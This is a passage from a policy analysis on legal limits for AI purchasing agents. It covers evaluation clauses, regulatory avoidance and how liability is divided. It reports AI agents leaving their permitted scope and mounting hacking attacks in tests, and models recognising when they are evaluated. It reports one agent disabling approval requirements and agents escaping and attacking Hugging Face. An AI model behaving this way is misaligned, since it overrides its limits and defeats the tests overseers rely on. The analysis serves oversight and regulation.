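| Model | Without a confirmation policy | With a confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when to ask the user. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rates don't predict ordinary use. But the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by about four-fifths without any change to the model. So a legal test would have to cover the whole agent, with the instructions and tools it will use, because certifying the model alone would reveal little about a particular deployment.

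Results also vary widely between tests of what looks like the same property. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with very hard hacking tasks and a tempting target outside the permitted area. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. But Astra left its scope in 29.2% of AISI's runs, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would therefore have met a legal limit that used OpenAI's test, but probably not one that used AISI's. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero rate on its test doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary.

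Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, according to OpenAI. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next release showed more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra.

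Models may find it harder to recognise a test that replays real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulation, and used an AI monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one case, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour to fix failing tests, and Astra gave it every available permission and turned off the requirement for each action to be approved. But in 9.6% of these simulated runs, Astra's reasoning still showed awareness that it was being tested.

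A scope test also has a more basic limitation. Both purchasing agents under the $50,000 cap would pass it perfectly, because neither does anything it may not do. To distinguish them, a tester has to raise the cap and see who spends more. An invented clause could require both tests:

> 1. A deployer shall not let a purchasing agent place orders until a tester approved by the market surveillance authority has tested it with the model, instructions and tools that the deployer will use.
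> 2. The tester shall run the agent at least 1,000 times on undisclosed, simulated purchasing tasks based on real orders. At least 300 of the runs shall use tasks that the agent cannot complete within its mandate.
> 3. The agent fails if it attempts an action outside its mandate in more than 0.5% of runs. An attempt counts even if a control blocks it.
> 4. The tester shall repeat at least 50 tasks with twice the budget, and report how much more the agent spends and what the extra spending achieves.
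> 5. The tester shall send every result to the authority. After each failure, the next test of that agent, or of a modified version, shall have twice as many runs.
> 6. The deployer shall keep the results for two years, and shall report to the authority each month how often its controls block the deployed agent. A pass does not relax any other limit.
> 7. The authority may run its own tests, order the deployer to suspend the agent, and fine a deployer that breaches paragraph 1 or 6.

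The impossible tasks in paragraph 2 recreate the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. Paragraph 5 deals with repeated attempts. An agent that strays in 1% of runs has about a 7% chance of passing a test of 1,000 runs. A developer that submitted ten slightly different versions of that agent would have about an even chance of passing at least once. If the test doubles in size after each failure, the chance of ever passing stays below 8%.

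Even if an agent never strays in 1,000 runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate of straying on similar tasks is below about 0.3%. Paragraph 6 helps because blocked orders come from real work, which an agent has less reason to mistake for a test.

Paragraph 4 sets no pass mark because an agent with twice the budget might have good reasons to spend more, such as buying a bulk pack that is cheaper per unit or avoiding a shortage that would stop the factory. The authority could use the test result to decide which deployers to inspect first. The result comes closer to measuring ambition than anything else in the clause, but a developer could train an agent to leave money unspent in tests, and an agent could be ambitious in ways that don't involve spending.

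The clause would also be expensive for a small workshop. A legislator could exempt agents with small budgets, or let one test cover many identical deployments.

### Which limits track ambition most closely?

This ranking considers how well each limit separates a satisficing agent from a maximising one, not how easy it is to enforce:

| Rank | Limit | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completion criterion | It states how much is enough and blocks the excess, at least for the quantity it measures |
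| 2 | Cap on acquisitions | Stock, credentials and contracts are useful for almost any further goal, so an ambitious agent tends to gather them |
| 3 | Task scope | It closes off extreme methods, but the agent can pursue the permitted ones as hard as it likes |
| 4 | Resource budget | A maximising agent tends to use it up, but so does a modest agent with a tight budget |
| 5 | Autonomy level | It decides who approves an action, and a closely supervised agent can still want more |
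| 6 | Time limit | An agent can sign a three-year contract in two minutes, while a modest monitoring agent may run for years |

The completion criterion is the best proxy for ambition only when someone can state how much is enough. A 30-day supply works well for spare parts, but any target would be arbitrary for an agent told to raise the factory's profits, and its owner would probably want it to continue after reaching the target. The cap on acquisitions is then the better proxy, because it doesn't depend on the goal. It rests on the same reasoning as the impact penalties that Turner and colleagues tested.

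Other stopping conditions, such as an emergency stop, don't belong in the ranking because they apply equally to both agents. But if the manufacturer stops the purchasing agent during a test and the agent tries to place one more order, the inspector learns something about its disposition that the budget records wouldn't show.

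## How would deployers comply with the letter of the limits and avoid their purpose?

Even a limit that tracks ambition well, such as a completion criterion, does little if the deployer can rearrange its business to avoid it. The manufacturer could comply with the wording by splitting its agent's work between companies, signing a new mandate every quarter or describing the agent as a test. Studies of other thresholds suggest that some firms do this kind of thing when the saving is large enough. How much harm the avoidance does depends on whether firms have to change what they do or only how they describe it.

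### Avoidance, arbitrage and breach

Creative compliance means meeting the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan analysed it in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), drawing on British company accounting. Some companies borrowed through businesses they controlled in practice but had designed to fall outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. This kept the debt off the group's accounts without breaking the accounting rules.

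Regulatory arbitrage, as Fleischer (2010) defines it in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, is exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to reduce its regulatory cost without changing its economics much. If a law capped only the agents that a company operates itself, a manufacturer could avoid the cap by paying a procurement firm to operate the same agent. The manufacturer would still get the same parts.

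Avoiding a limit is different from breaching it. A manufacturer that deletes orders from its log has broken the record-keeping rule, and an inspector can prove this without considering the rule's purpose. Not every response to a threshold is avoidance, either. A manufacturer that cuts its agent's spending from $60,000 to $49,000 to stay under a cap has complied with the cap's purpose as well as its letter.

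### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms responded.

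The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size rises. In French manufacturing, it dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees and stayed below the earlier trend at larger sizes. From this break, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties that begin at 50 employees were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

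A firm could avoid the threshold by splitting into two companies with 25 employees each. But the break also appeared among firms that belonged to no larger group, so splitting can't explain all of it. Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting was a major cause either, partly because France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees.

Later research challenged this. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) found that the spike in firms with 49 employees disappears in administrative data on employees. Many firms that reported 49 employees apparently had more. A working paper by Askenazy and colleagues on the same finding adds that under-reporting carries no substantial penalty and that the threshold may have had little effect on firms' growth.

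Garicano and colleagues had also seen a fainter jump in a second set of records. They argue that their cost estimate depends mainly on the shortage of firms with well over 50 employees, which appears in both sets. So the duties may still have been costly, but the spike is poor evidence that firms stopped hiring.

Much of what looked like avoidance was therefore probably false reporting, and the remedy is better checks more than better drafting. A regulator that relied on the manufacturer's own count of its agents would risk the same problem. The rule still covered most manufacturing output, because firms with more than 58 employees produced 71.6% of it and few of them could plausibly claim to have 49.

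France has since made the threshold easier to avoid lawfully. Under a 2019 reform, a firm generally crosses a threshold only after reaching it for five consecutive calendar years, according to Soulier Avocats' *What are the labor implications of the so-called PACTE Law*. A firm that drops below 50 employees in the fourth year starts the count again. Some duties begin sooner, such as the works council's wider role, which starts after 12 consecutive months at 50, according to Scheffer and Wira of the consultancy RSM. A grace period like this would work badly for agents, because the manufacturer could restart the count by briefly switching its agent off.

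### Cars tuned to a decimal point

The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps. Since 1991, it has been $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) investigated whether manufacturers adjusted their cars to qualify for a lower step.

Without tuning, ratings just above and just below a step should be about equally common. Between 1991 and 2009, 150 taxed models fell just on the lower-tax side of a step and 99 just on the higher-tax side. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, and vehicles not subject to the tax showed no similar pattern. The response was strongest at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax begins. Of the car models within one mile per gallon of that point, 82% were above it, compared with a predicted 57%.

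Manufacturers can make such adjustments late in a car's design with lighter parts, low-friction lubricants or small changes to its shape. These changes save some fuel, so the rule still has part of its effect. But a manufacturer could save $800 in tax by gaining the last tenth of a mile per gallon before a typical step in the tax, and nothing by making an equally useful improvement elsewhere. Sallee and Slemrod estimate that this late tuning produced a net social loss of $10.50 per car, whereas a smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70, assuming that the average tax rate reflects the true value of saving fuel.

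The exemption for light trucks left a larger gap. It was meant to spare farm and commercial vehicles, but it also covered vans and sport-utility vehicles. When the tax began to apply in 1985 to cars rated around 20 miles per gallon, the market share of those cars fell sharply and the share of trucks jumped. Sallee and Slemrod cite this as evidence that manufacturers designed vehicles to qualify as trucks. A vehicle that switched category escaped the tax entirely. They also mention that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

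A law on agents could reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold by increasing duties gradually. If an agent needed no tests at $49,999 in monthly spending and a full audit at $50,000, many deployers would stop at $49,999. They would have less reason to do so if the number of required tests rose with spending.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars complied with emissions limits only during official tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars detected these tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had run. The cars cleaned their exhaust fully during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

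This broke American law, which prohibits such "defeat devices", and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. The limit had almost no effect on these cars in normal use, but other manufacturers could meet it. Researchers at West Virginia University, whose road tests helped expose the software, also drove a BMW diesel that mostly stayed within the limit.

Volkswagen's repair in Europe raised a question closer to creative compliance. The new software cleaned the exhaust fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C. European law allowed a device to reduce cleaning when this was needed to protect the engine. In 2022, after the cars had been on the road for years, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exception could not cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

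The European Union now also tests new car models on public roads. The equivalent for a purchasing agent would be to inspect its real orders as well as its performance in a certified test. Otherwise, a manufacturer could submit the agent for testing with cautious instructions and replace those instructions the next day.

### Chips designed for an export rule

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that met or exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the threshold. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same to its newer H100 and sold the result as the H800.

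The rule had little effect on these chips. They were slower when thousands worked together, but engineers could partly compensate for this. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the US government replaced the data-exchange threshold with thresholds that combined processing performance and performance per unit of chip area. One new threshold was a performance score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, compared with roughly 15,800 for the H100.

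The second threshold kept much more of its effect because it measured processing performance, which Nvidia couldn't reduce without making the chip much less useful for training. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance. But the rule didn't limit memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, which helps when a trained model answers users.

### The same moves with a purchasing agent

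The manufacturer has little reason to avoid a cap it sets itself, because it can raise the cap. Avoidance matters more for limits the manufacturer can't choose freely, such as the 12-month maximum term, the approval rules and the 20% limit on a supplier's output. It also matters when an authority has ordered the manufacturer to lower a cap.

| Limit | Move that fits the wording | What the rule could cover instead |
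|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Rename restocking "supply-chain resilience", so that a warehouse lease seems to belong to the task | The actions open to the agent, with a recorded reason for each change of task |
| Time | Sign an identical mandate each time the old one ends | All successive mandates for the same work |
| Resource budget | Divide the work among subsidiaries or outside buying firms | Everyone who buys for the same business |
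| Autonomy level | Have a junior employee approve every order unread | Whether the approver refuses bad test requests |
| Stopping condition | Let suppliers keep ownership of parts on the manufacturer's shelves, so that its own stock never reaches 30 days' supply | All parts available to the deployer, whoever owns them |
| Cap on acquisitions | Put supply contracts in a partner's name | Whatever the agent can use or direct |
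| Any limit | Move the deployment to a foreign affiliate | Agents whose orders take effect in the country |
| Any limit | Call the agent a "tool", or its work a "test" | Software that can commit money, whatever its name |

Some of these moves have ordinary business reasons. Many factories save money by letting suppliers own the parts on factory shelves until someone uses them. A law that treated every such arrangement as avoidance would penalise firms that had never considered the stopping condition. The stock formula can include these parts regardless of why the manufacturer chose the arrangement. An aggregation rule likewise applies whether or not anyone meant to escape a cap, so dividing a budget among twenty agents, as in the earlier example, matters less.

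Existing law partly addresses the last two moves. The EU AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it. Its exemption for research and testing before a system's release doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions. If a law on purchasing agents followed this model, the manufacturer couldn't escape the limits by running a three-year "pilot" with real suppliers and money. A national authority may still struggle to inspect a foreign affiliate's servers, so the duties should also bind the domestic company that receives the parts.

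### An offence of structuring

One remedy is to ban splitting an activity to stay below a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under 31 USC 5324, a person who splits a transaction to evade that report commits a crime, even if the money came from a legal source. Splitting $18,000 into two $9,000 deposits for this purpose is an offence, although neither deposit alone would trigger a report.

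Purpose is hard to prove fairly. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each to avoid the reports banks must file on larger cash transactions. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury hadn't needed to find that he knew splitting the transactions this way was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that a defendant knew about the reports and meant to evade them.

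This made the offence easier to enforce but also exposed lawful businesses to seizures. A shop might deposit cash in small amounts because its insurance covers only $10,000. In 2017 a US Treasury inspector general reported that the seized money appeared to come from legal sources in about nine out of ten sampled structuring investigations. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. Banks still report many suspected cases, but there is little direct evidence of how much structuring the offence deters, because nobody can count the deposits that people decided not to split.

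For agents, a company's emails could be evidence of purpose. A message saying "set up three more buying companies before the cap starts" would be strong evidence. But the purchasing agent might divide an order without anyone telling it to. Nobody at the manufacturer would then have had the required purpose, and the software can't commit the offence. A structuring offence could therefore support an aggregation rule but not replace it.

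### The double reasonableness test

The UK Parliament passed a general anti-abuse rule for tax in 2013. The rule applies to abusive arrangements that had a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax law.

Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. A judge who thinks an arrangement was unreasonable must also decide whether somebody else could reasonably hold the opposite view. If so, the arrangement stands. The judge considers whether the arrangement fits the policy of the tax law, whether it includes contrived steps, and whether it exploits a shortcoming in the rules.

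Suppose the manufacturer has four factories, each with its own purchasing agent under a local manager. A reasonable person could defend that arrangement, even if it also results in four caps. It would be much harder to defend four companies that share one factory, one buyer and one bank account, and divide the parts list alphabetically.

American courts use comparable tests to distinguish deals with a business purpose from deals made mainly for tax reasons. Borek, Frattarelli and Hart (2014), in *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?*, propose examining such deals through the property rights theory of the firm, which explains ownership partly by who needs control of an asset. Applying this to the four companies would mean asking whether separate ownership gives anyone useful control, which it probably doesn't if one buyer still makes every decision.

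The British test protects people who could not have known that they had gone too far, but it doesn't cover milder avoidance and it creates uncertainty near the boundary. An independent panel gives opinions on cases before the tax authority applies the rule, which helps others see where the boundary lies. Its first published opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded staff with gold bullion.

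The tax authority's estimates of revenue lost to avoidance have fallen since 2013. That doesn't prove the rule works, because from 2014 the government also made many users of avoidance schemes pay disputed tax in advance, which removed much of the benefit of delay.

### Purpose clauses and adjustable thresholds

A purpose clause states what a law is for, which helps courts choose between possible readings. It could help a court decide that "purchasing agent" includes software that drafts orders for another program to approve, but it couldn't let the court read a $50,000 cap as $40,000. Courts are also reluctant to extend penalties beyond a law's wording, as the Ninth Circuit showed when it applied lenity in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

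Broad statements of purpose have a discouraging record in accounting. British companies hid debt in businesses that weren't technically subsidiaries, even though their accounts already had to give a "true and fair view". McBarnet and Whelan doubted that broad principles would end creative compliance, because companies press for detailed guidance and then work around the details.

The alternative is to let a regulator change the numbers. US officials took about a year to close the gap that allowed sales of the A800 and H800, and they didn't need a new act of Congress. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission amend the computing threshold at which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. By contrast, the steps and amounts of the Gas Guzzler Tax haven't changed since 1991, and inflation has eroded the amounts.

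Companies can lose money when a rule changes after they have designed a product to comply with it. In April 2025 the US government began requiring an export licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the previous rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it had expected to use for Chinese orders. US policy on these exports has changed several times since. Longer notice would reduce such losses but would also give buyers time to stock up before a new limit applied.

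### An anti-avoidance clause for the purchasing agent

A draft could combine these remedies:

> 1. The purpose of these limits is to restrict what all the agents serving a business can together do without a person's informed decision.
> 2. The market surveillance authority may disregard an arrangement if avoiding a limit was one of its main purposes and, given the purpose in paragraph 1, nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable way to run the business. The authority shall then apply the limit as if the arrangement did not exist.
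> 3. Before disregarding an arrangement, the authority shall obtain and publish the opinion of an independent panel. A deployer may ask the authority in advance whether paragraph 2 applies, and the authority shall answer within 30 days.
> 4. The authority may fine a deployer for an arrangement only if the deployer concealed it, or used it after a published opinion or an answer under paragraph 3 had found a materially similar arrangement abusive.
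> 5. The authority may change a numerical threshold in these rules after three months' notice. The change shall lapse after 12 months unless the legislature confirms it.

Under paragraph 2, the authority could treat the manufacturer's four alphabetical companies as one, with a single shared cap. Under paragraph 4, it couldn't fine the first manufacturer to try this openly, which is a weakness because every new scheme could be used once without a fine. But the authority could still stop the arrangement, and a company that expected to lose the benefit within months would have less reason to pay for the scheme.

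The panel and the advance answers would need staff who understand purchasing, and a small regulator might receive hundreds of requests. Publishing standard answers to common questions, such as whether two factories may have separate agents, would reduce this work.

### Are avoidable limits worth having?

The evidence suggests that a rule can still be useful when someone can avoid it. Most French output came from firms well above the threshold, and the second chip rule greatly reduced the training power of the chips Nvidia could sell. Garicano and colleagues also note that tax researchers are generally surprised by how little people cheat, given the incentives.

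Lawful avoidance also costs money. A French firm that splits in two must file separate accounts, show that each part runs independently and accept some loss of control. Among taxed cars, models with higher sales were more likely to fall on the lower-tax side of a step in the tax schedule, probably because the manufacturer could spread the engineering cost over more sales.

Agents could make some forms of avoidance much easier, since copying a purchasing agent takes minutes while dividing a workforce can take months. The French results may therefore underestimate how many deployers would respond to a limit on each agent. The law can counter this by attaching limits to things that are expensive to duplicate, such as companies, factories and bank accounts. If a separate subsidiary costs $15,000 a year to run, few manufacturers would create one just to buy a few more bearings.

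The deployers most likely to pay to get around a limit are those that gain most from exceeding it, and these probably include the ones with the most ambitious agents. If 95 out of 100 manufacturers comply and the other five buy up a region's supply of bearings, the compliance rate will look high even though rival factories run short. An authority with few inspectors should start with deployers that set up new purchasing companies or move their agents abroad shortly before a limit takes effect.

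## Which duties should fall on model providers, platforms and deployers?

Nearly every clause drafted so far puts its duties on the deployer, in this case the manufacturer, which can't perform all of them. The manufacturer knows how many bearings it needs, but the agent platform controls the processes that someone would have to stop, and the model provider usually knows most about how the model behaves. A law should give each duty to the party that can carry it out, and let outsiders harmed by an agent claim compensation from any firm whose failure contributed.

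### What each party knows, can block and can pay for

The manufacturer knows how fast its factory uses parts, which suppliers it trusts and how many other agents it runs. It can withdraw supplier logins and refuse to pay an invoice it isn't liable for. But it usually can't change the agent's software or stop a process running on another company's servers.

The platform can see each tool call, the credentials it uses and any subagents the agent starts, and can block a call before it goes out. It doesn't know whether 10,000 bearings is a sensible order, or what the manufacturer's agents spend through other platforms. The model provider can test how often its model fails to follow instructions. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also refuse further requests to it, though it may not be able to tell a real order from a simulated one.

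Model providers, platforms and deployers often can't have people watch every step an agent takes. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that in many cases agents work too fast and do too much for detailed human supervision. He said that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A law that required a small workshop to supervise its agent at all times would therefore impose a duty that AI companies often can't meet. A duty to set up a control and test it is more realistic.

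A firm's ability to pay damages matters because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a control costs $10,000 and cuts the chance of a $3 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a workshop with $200,000 of assets would save only $1,000 in expected damages, so it might not buy the control. A law can require the control directly or make a richer firm liable as well.

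In the table below, the primary duty-holder puts each limit in place, and the backup acts if that fails.

| Limit | Primary duty-holder | Backup duty-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Deployer: lists the permitted parts, suppliers and actions | Platform: blocks tool calls outside the lists |
| Time | Platform: ends the agent and its scheduled jobs on the end date | Deployer: withdraws supplier logins and payment mandates |
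| Resource budget (money) | Deployer: keeps one running total for all accounts | Platform: caps the orders that it handles |
| Resource budget (computing) | Platform: refuses model calls above the allowance | Model provider: limits the account's use |
| Autonomy level | Deployer: names approvers and tests them | Platform: holds an action until an approver replies |
| Stopping condition (completion) | Deployer: keeps the stock record and sets the threshold | Platform: checks each order against that record |
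| Stopping condition (emergency) | Platform: ends all processes on request | Model provider: cuts off the account's access to the model |

The model provider appears only as a backup because a deployer or platform can apply all five limits without changing the model. The provider's more important duty is to tell deployers and platforms what its tests found, such as how often the model acts outside its scope.

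The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would impose a stronger duty on model providers. It would require top AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That might suit a dangerous model, but it goes too far when one purchasing agent is faulty, because suspending the model would also stop other customers' agents, including those that monitor machines for faults. The table therefore requires the provider to cut off only a single account.

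### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the AI Act regulates both the model and the finished agent. The model provider has duties for the model, including extra ones if it poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. If the agent is high-risk, the system provider, which supplies the finished agent, has a long list of duties, and the deployer has a shorter one. Since the purchasing agent isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require anyone to cap its spending.

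Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these would apply if the manufacturer used its purchasing agent to shortlist job applicants. It would become the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer, and would need to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and have the system assessed. The company that supplied the agent would normally have to give it the necessary information and technical access. But the supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. The manufacturer could then have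 a provider's duties without the documents it needs to perform them.

Article 25 applies according to an agent's purpose, not the extent of its authority. The manufacturer could raise the agent's budget from $50,000 to $5 million without becoming a provider, because its purpose would still be to buy parts.

A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to an agent that keeps memories and gains new tools while it works. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That conclusion puts the burden on the provider, but if the drift began with instructions the agent saved while working for the manufacturer, each firm could plausibly blame the other.

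The problem grows when an agent combines parts from several firms, such as a model from one, planning software from another and a link to a supplier's website from a third. Nannini and colleagues advise the system provider to start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. It exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so a provider that builds on open-source planning software may get no help from its developers.

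An inventory also goes out of date when the manufacturer connects a new stock database, or when the agent asks an outside agent for quotes. Nannini and colleagues note that earlier scholarship found the Act's assumption of fixed roles holds less well when systems delegate work. A legislator could require whichever firm adds a connection to update the inventory before the agent uses that connection.

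### Two American liability proposals

No federal statute in the United States specifically addresses liability for AI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law behind Amazon's claims against Perplexity, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. That is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was accessing a computer without authorization.

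On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would set different rules for businesses that run agents and those that develop them, according to the news site MeriTalk. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such conduct.

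Suppose the purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's ordering system and moves the manufacturer's orders to the front of the queue. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A manufacturer that had followed its platform's instructions and heard of no earlier trouble would probably not be reckless, but one that had ignored three warnings might be. The developer's test is closer to negligence, because nobody has to prove that the developer consciously ignored the risk. Developers that publish tests of their models' hacking skills would struggle to deny knowing about those skills, so most disputes would be about which safeguards were reasonable.

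Different tests make sense because a developer can study an agent's abilities far better than a parts buyer can. However, in MeriTalk's summary the agent has to be reckless, and the law doesn't recognise a state of mind in software. Hawley put this better in an opinion article before the announcement, which referred to users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that lawfully bought a supplier's whole output, though a manufacturer could use its recorded limits as evidence that it hadn't been reckless.

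Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This could help the supplier in the example, which has no contract with the developer. The bill's effect on deployers would depend on whether a court could reduce the developer's share of liability when the manufacturer had set no limits.

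Neither proposal is law as of December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain.

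### State cases and the gap before deployment

States have started to use existing laws. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over incidents that included its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is an unlawful interference with the public's rights. California courts have accepted nuisance claims against companies that promoted lead paint for homes, though an attack on one company less obviously injures the public.

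The complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That number is hard to interpret without a definition of "losing control", which could cover anything from a stray web request to a break-in. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on these allegations.

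Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that such an investigation need not lead to charges. The Arizona investigation is separate from the consumer-fraud suit Mayes filed in October over ChatGPT's effects on minors (KJZZ, *Mayes sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes Arizona kids to serious harms*, 2026).

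The California case concerns conduct that rules on "deployment" could easily miss. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no customer had deployed them, and OpenAI was still experimenting with the models. A developer in the same position in Europe could argue that the AI Act's exemption for testing before release still applied because it had planned a closed test, even though the agents escaped.

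The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a US House discussion draft from June, could widen this gap. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States would keep their general laws and their authority over activities at or after deployment, so California's suit could continue, but a state might not be able to require limits on agents in training. The draft would put federal duties on frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a smaller company that trained a capable agent would be exempt from those as well.

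According to Dickinson Wright, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". Such an order would apply before deployment and would bind only OpenAI.

A legislator could close the gap by treating a developer as the deployer of any agent it runs in training or testing. The main objection is that safety testers often have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. The limits should therefore apply to the test environment, not the model's skills. They could include a list (empty by default) of outside systems the agents may reach, a cap on the number of agents and the amount of computing, an end time for each run, and a person on call who can stop it. An inspector could test the limits by making a harmless attempt to contact an outside server. Since a developer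 may start thousands of runs a day, each mandate would have to cover a whole test environment rather than a single run.

### Contracts that move the burden

While legislators debate developers' liability, providers are using contracts to pass it to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that a major provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

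These terms bind only the parties who agreed to them, so a supplier whose computers the purchasing agent damaged could still sue the model provider. But if the manufacturer promised in its contract to reimburse the provider for such claims, the provider might recover the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then pay for a fault in a model it can't examine, and the provider would have less reason to fix the model.

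Buyers with enough bargaining power can instead negotiate limits on the agent into the contract. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends an "authorized action profile" that, like the mandate in the earlier clauses, states the agent's purpose, the systems it can reach and the approvals it needs. The buyer can also demand transaction caps, rate limits, a way to undo actions, and logs that show whether the agent stayed within its profile. Mayer Brown advises buyers to make any action outside the profile a breach of contract.

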